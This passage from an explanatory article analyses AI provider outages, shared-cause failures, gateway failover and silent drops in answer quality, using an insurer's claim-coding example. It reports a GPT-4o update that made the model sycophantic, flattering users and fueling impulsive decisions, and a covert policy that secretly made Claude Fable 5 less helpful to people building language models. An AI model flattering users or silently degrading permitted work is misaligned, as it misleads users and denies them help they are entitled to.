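| xAI | 61 | 234 |
| Google | 37 | 218 |

Wu doesn't report how often the companies' disruptions overlapped. If the disruptions were independent, Anthropic and OpenAI would have been disrupted at the same time for about 46 hours over the 22 months, or roughly six hours a quarter. The same formula gave 0.4 minutes with the September uptimes. The results differ mainly because Wu's registry counts a full hour of downtime whenever some requests to one model fail during that hour. By that measure, each company was disrupted more than 5% of the time, compared with 0.5% or less in the September figures.

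Few customers would have lost service for all of those six hours, because many disruptions affect only one model or feature. The insurer would lose service only if both models it uses failed at the same time. Its own gateway logs, which show when each provider failed to answer, would give it a better estimate than either public source. Wu has published the registry, so other researchers could measure the overlap directly.

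Wu's data also suggest that many traders who use automated programs on the Ethereum blockchain waited for OpenAI to recover from disruptions instead of switching to another company's tools. Each new program leaves a public record when its owner releases it. During OpenAI's disruptions, releases of one common type fell to 68% of their usual rate (95% confidence interval 48% to 94%), while programs already running kept trading as usual. However, the blockchain doesn't show which AI tools the traders use, and releases did not clearly fall when Wu pooled disruptions at all the companies.

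Providers gave no root cause in 95% of the status reports in the registry. Among the developer disruptions with a stated cause, 20% came from new deployments or configuration changes, like OpenAI's outage in December 2024. Overload accounted for 19%, software bugs for 15% and network routing for 14%. The largest group, at 27%, came from faults in cloud services that the AI companies depend on, which can disrupt several providers at once.

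## Outages that hit several providers at once

Competing AI companies often buy network services, cloud computing and data-center space from the same suppliers. When a shared supplier fails, a customer who uses two of these companies may lose access to both.

### A shared network: Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that websites place between themselves and their visitors to speed up pages and filter out malicious traffic. About 20% of websites use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A request to one of these sites goes to Cloudflare first, so a fault there can stop the request even when the site's own computers are working.

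Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage to a change in a database's permissions. A program used that database to build a file listing the features that a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether a request comes from a bot. After the change, the database returned duplicate entries, and the file exceeded the 200-feature limit of Cloudflare's traffic-routing software. The software crashed, and visitors received server errors.

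The program rebuilt the file every five minutes. Engineers were still rolling out the new permissions, so some files were faulty and others were fine, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

ChatGPT went down, and SiliconANGLE wrote that Claude reportedly had trouble too. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude's website could therefore have seen the same error page. The fault was on the route to the AI companies, not in their models, so another route to the same model might have worked, such as GPT through Azure or Claude through Bedrock. The reports mostly cover the chat products, so it is less clear how many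 API requests failed.

Some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Sites that blocked bots therefore blocked real people. A blocked request usually gets code 403 (no permission). A gateway that switches providers only after a server error would have treated the 403 as the sender's mistake and not tried the backup.

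### A shared cloud: Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud's Service Control system checks whether each request complies with a customer's policies and quotas. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change containing blank fields entered the system's database at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region.

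Google had rolled out the faulty code one region at a time to catch problems before they spread. But the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the rollout. OpenAI's tests had missed the fault behind its December 2024 outage in a similar way.

Google could no longer confirm what its customers were allowed to do, so it rejected or delayed their requests. The outage was mostly over by 1:40 p.m., according to Hicks's *ITOps Lessons From Outages at Google Cloud and OpenAI*. But Vertex AI, the service through which Google sells Gemini and models from other developers, was still returning server errors for some models at 4:13 p.m., according to a copy of Google's updates in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

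The outage also reached Cloudflare, which runs AI models through a service called Workers AI. Many Cloudflare products get their settings and login data from a storage service called Workers KV, and some of that storage appears to have been on Google Cloud. Hicks reports that 90.22% of requests to Workers KV failed and that Workers AI was among the products that had trouble. A customer using Vertex AI as the primary provider and Workers AI as the backup could have lost both because of a few blank fields in a Google database. The customer would have had little chance of spotting the connection beforehand, because most users of Workers AI never deal with Workers KV directly.

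Some cloud faults begin in a single region, which is a group of data centers. OpenAI (2026) describes one such outage on 23 July 2026. An infrastructure provider's maintenance system worked on more network devices than it was supposed to and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of the region. ChatGPT and the OpenAI API had more errors than usual for much of the next seven hours. The provider's automatic defense against attacks then prolonged the problems by dropping legitimate traffic in other regions as well.

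OpenAI did not name the provider. Another AI company on the same cloud might have avoided the first wave of errors if its servers were in a different region. Being in a different region would not have helped during Google's fault in June 2025, because the faulty policy reached all regions almost at once. Two AI companies on the same cloud therefore share some of its faults but not all, and a customer can't tell how many just by knowing which cloud they use.

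### Customers who move to a rival

An outage can also spread between companies that share no equipment if the first company's customers move to the second and overload it. This is a common explanation for the outages of 4 June 2024. According to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*, ChatGPT stopped working for many users at about 7:33 a.m. Pacific time and recovered at 10:17. Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed during the same period, and Claude was back by 9:10.

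The evidence for overload is strongest for Perplexity, whose site was over capacity after a surge in requests. Claude's website showed an error about rendering part of the page, which could have come from overload or an unrelated bug. None of the companies had responded to requests for comment when Tech Newsday published its article, and the overload explanation remains unconfirmed. Warren reported in The Verge that some users also had problems with Gemini, but it seems to have kept working for most people. This is consistent with either an overload that affected only smaller companies or a coincidence.

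An outage at one company could plausibly overload another because the companies differ so much in size. Suppose company A handles 80 requests a second, and company B handles 20 but can handle at most 25. If A fails and one in sixteen of its requests goes to B, B reaches its limit. Any more will cause errors for B's own customers, who don't use A.

When one provider goes down, its rivals don't always fail too. During one ChatGPT outage, Gemini and Claude mostly stayed up and had small increases in traffic, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. User complaints can also make a shared outage look more certain than it is. On 20 April 2026, LADbible reported trouble at ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, and quoted OpenAI's confirmation that some users couldn't reach ChatGPT or its API. For the other services, user complaints alone would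 not distinguish an outage from a brief slowdown.

Gateways could make overloads more likely. A person who finds ChatGPT down may try Claude after a few minutes, or may do something else. A gateway sends the request to the backup within seconds, and so do all the other gateways with the same settings. If many customers use the same two companies as primary and backup, an outage at one suddenly sends those customers' traffic to the other. A high rate limit lets a customer send more requests but doesn't guarantee that the backup has the capacity to answer them. For that, a customer would have to pay for reserved capacity or choose a backup that fewer others rely on.

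### Three services down on 3 September 2026

In the best-known overlap so far, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had trouble on the morning of Thursday, 3 September 2026. Grok's developer, xAI, now operates as SpaceXAI. The times below are Pacific. Most come from WIRED, and the later time for ChatGPT comes from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

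| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis data center |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 or 9:55 a.m. | A "routing error" |

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes. This matches the time from the start of ChatGPT's problems at 7:43 to the end of Claude's at 9:16.

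Other records give a shorter overlap. OpenAI told WIRED that it had put a fix in place by about 8:17. If that ended the errors, the overlap lasted 34 minutes, but OpenAI's status page later recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) includes a copy of the status page that lists the incident from 7:58 to 9:55, which would make the overlap 78 minutes.

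The effect on customers also depended on which Claude model they were using. Anthropic's early updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), list several affected models, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. At 8:25, Anthropic wrote that only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems. Half an hour later, the gateway operator APIYI was telling its customers in *Claude models are temporarily unavailable due to a provider-side incident* (2026) that requests to every Claude model were failing or timing out. Either APIYI's notice was out of date or Anthropic's updates understated the problem.

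APIYI's notice described OpenAI's API as largely normal and Gemini as unaffected. OpenAI's statement to WIRED mentioned only ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, but the summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists APIs among the services with errors. Some API requests may therefore have failed, especially before APIYI published its notice. Even so, the hypothetical insurer, with Claude as its primary and OpenAI's API as its backup, would probably have received codes for most of its claims that morning. Staff who relied on switching between the Claude and ChatGPT apps would have fared much worse. Some Gemini users also complained of problems, but Google recorded no incident.

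People first suspected the large network and cloud companies. Cloudflare denied any significant disruption and said its services were working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft reported no cloud outages that day, and Microsoft's public Azure dashboard showed no broad problem. But CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that the AI companies might share a supplier that public status pages don't cover.

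Claude and Grok share data centers. When SpaceXAI confirmed the Memphis outage, it also apologized to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Anthropic is one of its partners. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, a larger site in the city, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceXAI did not specify which site had failed. A fault at Colossus 2 would most easily explain trouble at both companies, since Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1.

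A data-center failure would also fit the errors Claude's users saw. According to IsDown's AI-written summary, many requests returned Anthropic's overload code, 529. A company that suddenly loses some of its computing capacity could well be unable to handle its usual traffic. But overload has many other causes, and Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok. Anthropic might have moved its traffic to another data center, or its problem might have had nothing to do with Memphis. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED.

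ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. Some X users suggested that people switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded it. Extra traffic could conceivably have exposed a routing fault, but OpenAI did not mention any surge. No company had linked the outages when Ticong wrote about them the next day.

### How surprising the overlap was

If ChatGPT and claude.ai outages were independent, September's published uptimes of 99.64% and 99.4% would imply that both apps are down at once for an average of 2.8 minutes a quarter. The 93-minute overlap is 33 times as long, or more than eight years' worth of expected joint downtime. It is weaker evidence against independence than it seems.

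One reason is that uptime figures can count a minute of partial outage as only 30% of a minute of downtime, and the outages on 3 September seem to have been partial. If all the downtime in the published figures came from partial outages counted this way, ChatGPT had some kind of problem 1.2% of the time and claude.ai 2% of the time. If those problems were independent, they would be expected to overlap for 31 minutes a quarter, and 93 minutes would be only nine months' worth of overlap.

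Averages also give a misleading picture of how chance overlaps happen. An average of 2.8 minutes a quarter doesn't mean that the two apps fail together for a couple of minutes every quarter. If outages at the two companies last *L*₁ and *L*₂ minutes and start at random times, those that overlap do so for this long on average:

*L*₁*L*₂ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

If each day's downtime in the data from Chu and colleagues was a single outage, outages averaged 82 minutes for ChatGPT and 104 for Claude, and an overlap between the two would last 46 minutes on average. Joint downtime of 2.8 minutes a quarter would then mean one such overlap about every four years, with none in between. Joint downtime of 31 minutes a quarter would mean one every four or five months.

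Chance overlaps are therefore rare but long, so one long overlap doesn't show that the providers' outages are linked. A customer who measured joint downtime for a single quarter would probably find either none or far more than the average. They would need years of records, or records from many pairs of providers, to tell whether overlaps happen more often than they would by chance.

The start times of Claude's and Grok's outages are more informative because they were only seven minutes apart. If all the Anthropic and xAI disruptions in Wu's registry had started at random times, a pair would start within seven minutes of each other about once in seven years. Under the extreme assumption that they all started within the same 40 working hours of the week, this would happen about once every 20 months. Choosing the seven-minute window after seeing the event also makes it look more unusual than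 it was.

A common cause is the most likely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages, though no company has confirmed it. The timing was unusual, Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI in Memphis, and SpaceXAI apologized to partners for an outage there. ChatGPT has no comparable link to Memphis, so the timing of its outage may well have been a coincidence.

### Adding shared faults to the uptime formula

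The formula for independent outages needs only one more term to allow for a common cause. Let *c* be the fraction of time for which a shared fault takes down both providers. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the fractions for which each is down because of its own faults, which are independent of each other. Both providers are then down for roughly this fraction of the time:

*c* + *s*₁*s*₂

Suppose a shared fault takes down both of the insurer's providers for one hour a year, or 15 minutes a quarter. Subtracting those 15 minutes from Claude's 648 minutes of downtime and OpenAI's 78 leaves 633 and 63, which would overlap by chance for about 0.3 minutes. The table shows how the result changes with the amount of shared downtime, with all figures in minutes per quarter.

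| Shared faults | Chance overlaps | Total joint downtime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 60.1 |

Even one minute of shared downtime a quarter is more than all the chance overlaps combined. When the providers share faults, the insurer gains almost nothing if each provider becomes more reliable on its own. If both providers halved the downtime from their separate faults, the 15.3 minutes would fall only to 15.1.

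A third provider helps only if the shared fault doesn't affect it. If all three depend on the same network, the 15 minutes of joint downtime remain. If the third is independent of the other two and has 99.5% uptime, joint downtime falls to about five seconds a quarter. So it makes sense to choose a backup that shares few dependencies with the primary, and a provider with slightly worse uptime could easily be the better choice.

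Estimating *c* is hard because shared outages are infrequent and some last for hours. Cloudflare's main outage in November 2025 lasted 182 minutes. If an outage like that made both ChatGPT and claude.ai unreachable once a year, it would add about 46 minutes of joint downtime per quarter, 16 times the 2.8 minutes expected if outages were independent. Data from the following six months might have given an estimate of zero for the shared part.

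Even with 15 minutes of shared downtime a quarter, though, the backup would still prevent almost 98% of the insurer's downtime.

### A model withdrawn by government order

A model can also become unavailable while all the computers are working. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

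The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about 42 times as long as the Claude API's total downtime in the September figures. Those figures cover the previous 90 days, including the whole withdrawal, but the API's uptime was still 99.5% because the API kept running and only stopped offering two of its models. The uptime figure therefore doesn't reflect the disruption to customers who had built products on those models.

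Using a second host for the same model may not help in such a case, because a government can order every company under its authority to stop offering the model. A customer who kept Claude on Bedrock as a backup for Claude from Anthropic would be well protected against a fault in Anthropic's servers but might have no protection against a legal order. A model from another developer would still be available, as would an older Claude model that the order didn't cover.

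But a government can restrict more than one developer. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. That measure was much milder, since it delayed access to a new model and took nothing away from existing customers. To protect against broader orders, the insurer could keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No company could switch that copy off remotely, though a government could still forbid its use.

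Failover may also not start automatically when a model disappears. If the API returns code 403 or 404 for the missing model, Salesforce's gateway would try the backup, but Traefik's example settings would pass the error to the application, and someone would have to change the settings by hand. A backup that a customer chose to cover an hour's outage would also have to handle requests for nearly three weeks.

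### The gateway as a single point of failure

A gateway adds another common cause of failure, because every request passes through it. If it stops, the application loses access to both providers, even if their models are working.

OpenAI had a brief failure of this sort inside its own systems. During a routine update to a service that supports ChatGPT conversations, the company accidentally removed a configuration that the service needed to route requests. Copies of the service already running in some clusters could no longer route them. At the worst point, the rate of successful conversation requests fell by about 35%, and retries briefly added to the traffic. Clusters that still had the configuration kept working normally. A customer's gateway can lose its settings in the same way, and it may have no unaffected clusters to handle some of the traffic.

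During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, most customers couldn't log in to the dashboard where they change their settings. The dashboard itself was mostly working, but its login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed. A customer who wanted to route traffic around Cloudflare may therefore have been unable to do so from the dashboard. The same could happen with a commercial gateway if its control panel runs on the same systems as the gateway.

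An organization can run the gateway itself instead, which removes one outside company from the chain, but the gateway and a provider may still fail from the same cause. If the insurer runs its gateway on AWS and uses Claude on Bedrock as its primary, a fault at AWS could take down both, leaving the insurer unable to reach its backup even though the backup is still working.

With 15 minutes of shared provider downtime a quarter, the insurer would have better uptime using the gateway than calling Claude directly with no backup, as long as the gateway itself was down for less than about 633 minutes, or ten and a half hours, in that quarter.

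The insurer can also do both, with its application normally using the gateway and calling Claude directly when the gateway doesn't respond. If the gateway has 99.99% uptime and its failures are independent of Claude's, both would be down at once for about four seconds a quarter. The application needs its own API key and has to send requests in a format that Claude accepts without the gateway's translation.

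A bypass that nobody has used for a year may have an expired key or an outdated model name. Ticong recommends testing a backup by temporarily removing the primary model from a workflow and checking that staff can still complete the task. The insurer could test its bypass by blocking the gateway for a few minutes on a quiet day and counting how many claims still receive a code.

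## Why failover does not catch wrong answers

A wrong answer normally arrives with HTTP status 200, so it doesn't trigger failover to another provider. A test that blocks the gateway for a few minutes would show the insurer whether its claims still receive codes, but not whether those codes are right.

### The error rate with a backup provider

As in the uptime formula, the primary is up for a fraction *a*₁ of the time and the backup for a fraction *a*₂. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the fractions of their answers that are wrong. The primary answers a fraction *a*₁ of all requests, so its wrong answers make up *a*₁*e*₁ of the total. The other 1 − *a*₁ go to the backup. If outages are independent, it answers a fraction *a*₂ of them, and its wrong answers make up (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂*e*₂ of the total. Dividing all the wrong answers by all the answers gives the error rate:

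[*a*₁*e*₁ + (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂*e*₂] / [*a*₁ + (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂]

This assumes that errors don't depend on outages, so each model is wrong equally often whether or not the other provider is down.

The example so far has assumed that each of the insurer's models miscodes 10% of claims. Suppose the backup instead miscodes only 6%. Out of a million claims, the primary codes 995,000 and gets 99,500 wrong, while the backup codes 4,997 and gets about 300 wrong. Together they miscode about 99,800 of 999,997 claims, or 9.98%, which is only 0.02 percentage points lower than before.

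The backup has added 300 wrong codes, because those claims would otherwise have had no code. The insurer should still be pleased, since almost 4,700 other claims now have the right code.

The table shows how little the backup's accuracy matters to the total.

| Backup's error rate | Error rate among all coded claims |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.95% |
| 6% | 9.98% |
| 10% | 10.00% |
| 20% | 10.05% |
| 100% | 10.45% |

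Even a perfect backup would leave the error rate at 9.95%, because it codes only one claim in 200. The 100% row covers the worst way the assumption about outages could fail. If the backup's instructions left out the code definitions, nearly every code it returned might be wrong. That would be a disaster during an outage but would barely change the quarterly error rate.

The insurer would gain far more by swapping the two providers. With the 6% model as the primary, the error rate falls to 6.00%. It would also be 6% with no backup, so the improvement comes from choosing a better model, not from failover.

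The formula does not include error agreement, so the result is 9.98% whether the models tend to miscode the same claims or different ones. If their errors were independent, the backup would correctly code 94% of the claims that the primary gets wrong, or about 93,500 of the 99,500. But the gateway never sends those claims to the backup, so even models with independent errors give no protection against wrong answers when the insurer uses only one answer.

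The formula also treats *e*₁ as fixed. In reality, a model's error rate can jump overnight while its uptime stays the same.

### Anthropic's bugs in August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these details:

| Fault | Start | Fix | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
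| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 to 16 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| The likeliest next word went missing | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for extremely long ones. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent many more to the wrong place. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

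The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might find an obvious syntax error.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then choosing at random among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token, because steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, and the same prompt could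 work on one request and fail on the next.

That third fault would be especially bad for the insurer. Claude often recovers from a single odd word in a long answer, according to Anthropic, but it can't recover in a one-letter answer. If the model gives C a probability of 95% and D most of the rest, losing the most likely token turns a correct C into a D, which is a valid code and would arrive with status 200.

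Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones and opened an investigation only in late August. Its own tests had not detected the problem, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which Claude had made mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

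Anthropic describes worse answers during those weeks, not rejected requests. A gateway would therefore have counted most of the affected requests as successes, and no circuit breaker would have opened.

Moving to another host would have helped a great deal. The second and third faults did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A customer with Claude on Vertex AI as a backup therefore had an almost unaffected copy of the same model available throughout, but failover would not have switched to it.

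### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Switching to another host of the same model does not help if the fault is in the model itself. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI doesn't give the share of conversations affected.

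The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the favorable results. Users' ratings may also have contributed to the problem. The update's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

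OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, whose users don't normally go through a gateway. If an API customer had received the same model, its gateway would have logged fluent, complete answers with code 200. At the insurer, such a model might agree with a policyholder who insists that old wear on a roof is storm damage, and return A (pay at once).

### Silent failures in 2026

A similar problem did reach OpenAI's API on 14 August 2026, when some requests to GPT-5.6 Terra returned incomplete or malformed answers, or answers with unexpected content. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's notice, which does not give the share of traffic affected. It also includes an AI-written summary that gives the duration as about 10.5 hours.

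OpenAI's published uptime seems to barely reflect the 14 August incident. Counting all 10.5 hours as a partial outage, at 30% of a full one, would have added 189 minutes of downtime. Its September figure implies only 78 minutes for the whole 90 days, which included the incident. Either OpenAI did not count the incident in full, or averaging across its models reduced its effect on the figure.

A gateway would have worked much better against a problem that GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, had a few weeks earlier. GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) reports that requests to the model failed intermittently on 20 July because the provider was returning errors, which can trigger a switch to another provider.

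A company can also weaken answers on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately made the model less helpful to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics learned of it from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, rather than by noticing bad answers. Anthropic apologized the next day and promised to make the restriction visible.

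Under the new policy, flagged requests openly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the API gives a reason when it refuses a request. Anthropic said it had originally hidden the safeguard because visible safeguards take longer to build, since people can probe them for weaknesses, and because hidden ones can be narrower and flag fewer harmless requests (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

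The change let software detect a failure that had been silent. This was possible because Anthropic's own systems had selected which answers to weaken. In the summer of 2025, those systems had no record of which answers were bad, so the API could not report them.

### Checking the format of each answer

A gateway handles every answer, so it could check the text as well as the status code. The simplest check is of the format. The insurer's gateway could accept a reply only if it is A, B, C or D, and treat anything else as a failed attempt. If a reply were empty or contained a stray Thai word, the gateway would then send the claim to the backup within seconds, before anyone had acted on the faulty reply.

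How much this helps depends on how many wrong answers are malformed. Suppose one percentage point of the primary's 10% error rate comes from replies that aren't valid codes, and the backup miscodes 6% of those claims. The error rate while the primary is up would fall from 10% to 9.06%. That is a much bigger improvement than the backup makes by covering outages, but the other nine points come from valid codes that are wrong, such as the D for the storm-damaged roof, and those errors remain.

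A format check would probably have caught some of the answers from GPT-5.6 Terra and many of the August 2025 answers that contained stray characters. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. A format check would not have caught an answer that changed from C to D, or a sycophantic answer.

Some providers can force a model's output into a required format. This prevents malformed replies, but it can also hide a fault. If the provider restricts the insurer's model to the four letters, a fault that would otherwise have produced a Thai word produces one of those letters instead, and the reply passes the check.

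### Test questions with known answers

The insurer could also send the model claims whose correct codes it already knows. Suppose that every hour its gateway sends the primary 200 past claims, chosen at random from a large set that experienced staff have coded. The model normally gets about 20 wrong, but chance alone makes this number vary. For *n* claims and an error rate *p*, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is:

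√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 claims and a 10% error rate, the standard error of the measured rate is 2.1 percentage points. The insurer might set an alarm for 29 or more wrong codes, about two standard deviations above the expected 20. Chance alone would set it off in nearly 3% of runs, or about once every day and a half.

Anthropic's routing fault shows what such an alarm could detect. Suppose that requests sent to the wrong server had an error rate of 50% instead of 10%, a figure invented for this example. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the overall error rate would have been 16.4%, and the alarm would have gone off in about 80% of runs. In the first weeks, when 0.8% were affected, the overall error rate would have been 10.3%, and the alarm would have gone off in about 4% of runs, hardly more often than by chance. Detecting the fault in the first weeks as reliably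 as in the worst hour would take about 70,000 test claims per run.

Sending the same 200 claims every time would reduce the noise, because every run would include the same difficult ones. But a fixed set would cover a narrower range of cases, so a fault that affected other kinds of claim could go unnoticed.

Frequent tests also cost money. An insurer that handles 10,000 claims a day would add almost half to its AI bill by sending 200 test claims an hour. Sending 200 once a day would add only 2%, but the daily test would have a 44% chance of taking place during a 10.5-hour problem like the one in August 2026.

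Tests find only the kinds of failure they cover, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Code. On 16 April 2026, it added an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes this and two other changes that made the tool worse between March and April. None of the three changes affected the API, but a customer who edits the instructions in its own software could easily make the same mistake. The insurer would need about 840 test claims to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in its error rate from 10% to 13%.

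When a test raises an alarm, the gateway can treat the primary as if it were down and send everything to the backup. Suppose the primary's error rate jumps to 30% for ten hours, and after one hour the gateway switches to the backup, which has a 6% error rate. The insurer codes about 3,750 claims in the remaining nine hours, so the switch prevents about 900 wrong codes. This is well worth doing, but the primary's normal 10% error rate produces about 90,000 wrong codes each quarter. The wrong code for the damaged roof is one of them, and it would not raise an alarm because it is part of the primary's normal error rate.

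### Alarms based on user feedback

People notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the faults in Claude Code. A gateway or application could count complaints, thumbs-down ratings or corrections by staff, and raise an alarm when the number rises.

Such an alarm can be slow. The first Claude Code change, which made the model reason less by default, took effect on 4 March, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The second made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning from 26 March until it was fixed on 10 April. The short-answer instruction lasted only four days. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reported that by late April several users said they had canceled their subscriptions.

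Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that users' complaints about model quality often turn out to be unfounded, which made the real fault of August 2025 notable. A gateway that switched providers whenever complaints rose might sometimes move everyone to a worse model when nothing had changed.

Ratings can also be misleading, as they were in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update. But once everyone had the update, OpenAI found the problem within three days, partly through user feedback. Feedback from a large and varied group of people may reveal problems that a small trial misses, especially if people can describe what went wrong instead of just clicking thumbs up or down.

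An honest customer whose claim the insurer sends to fraud investigators will probably complain, but one who is paid for a claim that should have been refused has every reason to keep quiet. A model that started to approve too many claims could therefore lead to fewer complaints than before.

Adjusters and investigators eventually find out what happened in the cases they handle, and their findings are better evidence than ratings. But the findings may come weeks after a 10.5-hour fault has ended. The insurer could still recheck the claims coded during the fault if its records show which model and host produced each code.

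## What changes for users when the backup answers

When the insurer's primary provider is down, another host or another model codes its claims, and some claims get a different code than the primary would have given them. The switch corrects errors only where the backup is right and the primary would have been wrong. If the backup corrects 50 claims and miscodes 50 others that the primary would have gotten right, 100 customers get a different result and the error rate stays the same.

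### The same model on several hosts

Moving to another host of the same model should change the answers least. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether it does. They sent the same prompts many times to a host and to a reference copy of the model, then compared the two sets of answers character by character. Let *m*(R,R) be the average number of matching characters between two answers from the reference copy, *m*(H,H) the average between two answers from the host, and *m*(R,H) the average between one of each. Apart from scaling, the distance between the host and the reference is:

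*m*(R,R) + *m*(H,H) − 2*m*(R,H)

If both copies give every answer with the same probability, the distance is zero. With the insurer's one-letter codes, two answers match if they are the same letter. Suppose the right code for a claim is C, and the reference copy returns C 90% of the time and D 10%. A host that returns C 80% of the time and D 20% is at a distance of 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74, or 0.02. A host that always returns C is at a distance of 0.82 + 1 − 2 × 0.90, which is also 0.02. The distance is the same even though the first host is right less often than the reference and the second is right more often.

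In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models, against the weights that Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave detectably different answers. Very few of these failures would be due to chance, because each test had a 1% false-alarm rate and an endpoint had to fail at least half of ten repeated tests. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon Bedrock's four. All of Azure's and Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

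A large distance between two versions of a model did not always mean a large loss of accuracy. On a set of programming tasks, distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference between versions.

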